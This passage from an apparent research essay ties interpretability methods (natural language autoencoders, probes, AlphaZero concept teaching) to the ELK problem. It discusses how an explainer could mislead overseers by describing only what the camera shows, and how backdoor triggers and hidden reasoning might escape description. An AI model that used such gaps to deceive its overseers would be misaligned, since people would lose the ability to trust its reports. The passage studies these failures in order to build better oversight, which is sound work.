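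So reconstruction only partly protects against an explainer that writes what readers find plausible. It improves on the ELK report's baseline strategy because nobody labels the descriptions, which leaves the verbaliser no labeller to imitate. But the verbaliser learned to write from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and training on the reconstruction score does little to correct the details.

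If a screen in the vault showed a perfect fake of the diamond, the predictor's activations would be much the same as for a real one, since the room, lighting and pedestal would be the same. If the screen's presence accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of the description would lower the score by at most 0.01, and the verbaliser might gain more by using those words to describe the lighting. A verbaliser could also score well by listing what the camera shows. Its readers would then conclude that the diamond was safe, just as if they had consulted a human simulator.

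*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), provides some evidence for this trade-off. Bazzani and Mossing tracked how often descriptions revealed a model's unstated reasoning on mathematics problems, and how well descriptions indicated when a book was written. Both measures improved early in training and then declined while the reconstructions kept getting better. They suggest that information useful to the reconstructor may be displacing information useful to an auditor.

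One possible remedy is to remove what two situations have in common. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with a secret word and described only the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models. The vault's owners could do the same only if they had a trustworthy situation to compare with the suspicious one.

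### How much the explanations help

Bazzani and Mossing's most encouraging result comes close to ELK's goal. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, estimate an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. They tried 32 ways of phrasing each request. With almost all of them, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations therefore contained information that it used poorly, or not at all, when asked directly. A much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so another reader could have supplied this information.

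They also improved the method by letting the verbaliser read 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier activations. In a short final phase, an AI judge rewarded claims that were true of the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially. But when they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can only check claims that the text settles, so it trains the verbaliser to be accurate about things people could have checked themselves. This leaves the ELK report's original question about easy and hard cases, which here is whether that accuracy carries over to claims about hidden reasoning.

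Another test of an explanation is whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour.

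The agent could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate, and this held for agents from three companies. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but they misled the agent or missed relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but included the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Reading what an activation contains may be a different task from predicting what would happen if the input changed. But one of the signs of knowledge in the ELK report is that a fact about the diamond has to affect the forecast, which is the same kind of dependence.

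Dingeto proposes changing the model being studied instead of the tool that reads it. During training, linear probes read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors are added to the model's loss. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this made the chosen facts easy to read with little harm to its predictions. Dingeto then edited explanations to contain lies while still scoring well on reconstruction. A new probe on the modified model distinguished the lies with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on an ordinary model scored 0.51, about chance.

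This directly answers MIRI's question about which world models allow ontology identification, since designers can build a model whose chosen concepts are easy to find. But they have to know the right values of those concepts during training. In the vault example, the label "the diamond is there" would come from the same people the camera can fool.

### Concepts that people don't have

Sparse autoencoders depend on someone recognising a feature, and the other methods depend on English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information in a network, such as the trigger for a backdoor, may be impossible for the network to put into words. A related problem is that a network may clearly represent a concept that people have no word for.

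Schut and colleagues looked for concepts like this in AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. They searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that another network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves. It also had to be new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

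They then taught the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few players, practice could account for some of the improvement, but the study suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples without anyone putting it into words. Teaching a concept is also a stricter test than giving it a plausible label, because a concept that researchers had only imagined would be unlikely to improve another player's moves.

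In 2025 Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed giving such concepts names. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that familiar words can mislead because a machine's version of a concept may differ from the human one. To add a word to a language model, they train only the list of numbers that represents it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They made one word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. People chose both of these concepts and taught them to the model. Using the method to learn a machine's own concepts remains a proposal.

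Dingeto's private codes were also new words for what was in a network, but only the reconstructor could use them. To learn such words, people would need examples and a way to check their understanding. A grandmaster can check by playing out the position to see who wins. If an AI taught the vault's owners a word for a particular transistor fault, they could check by causing that fault in a spare camera. They couldn't do this for a fault they were unable to reproduce, or for one whose effects only the AI could detect.
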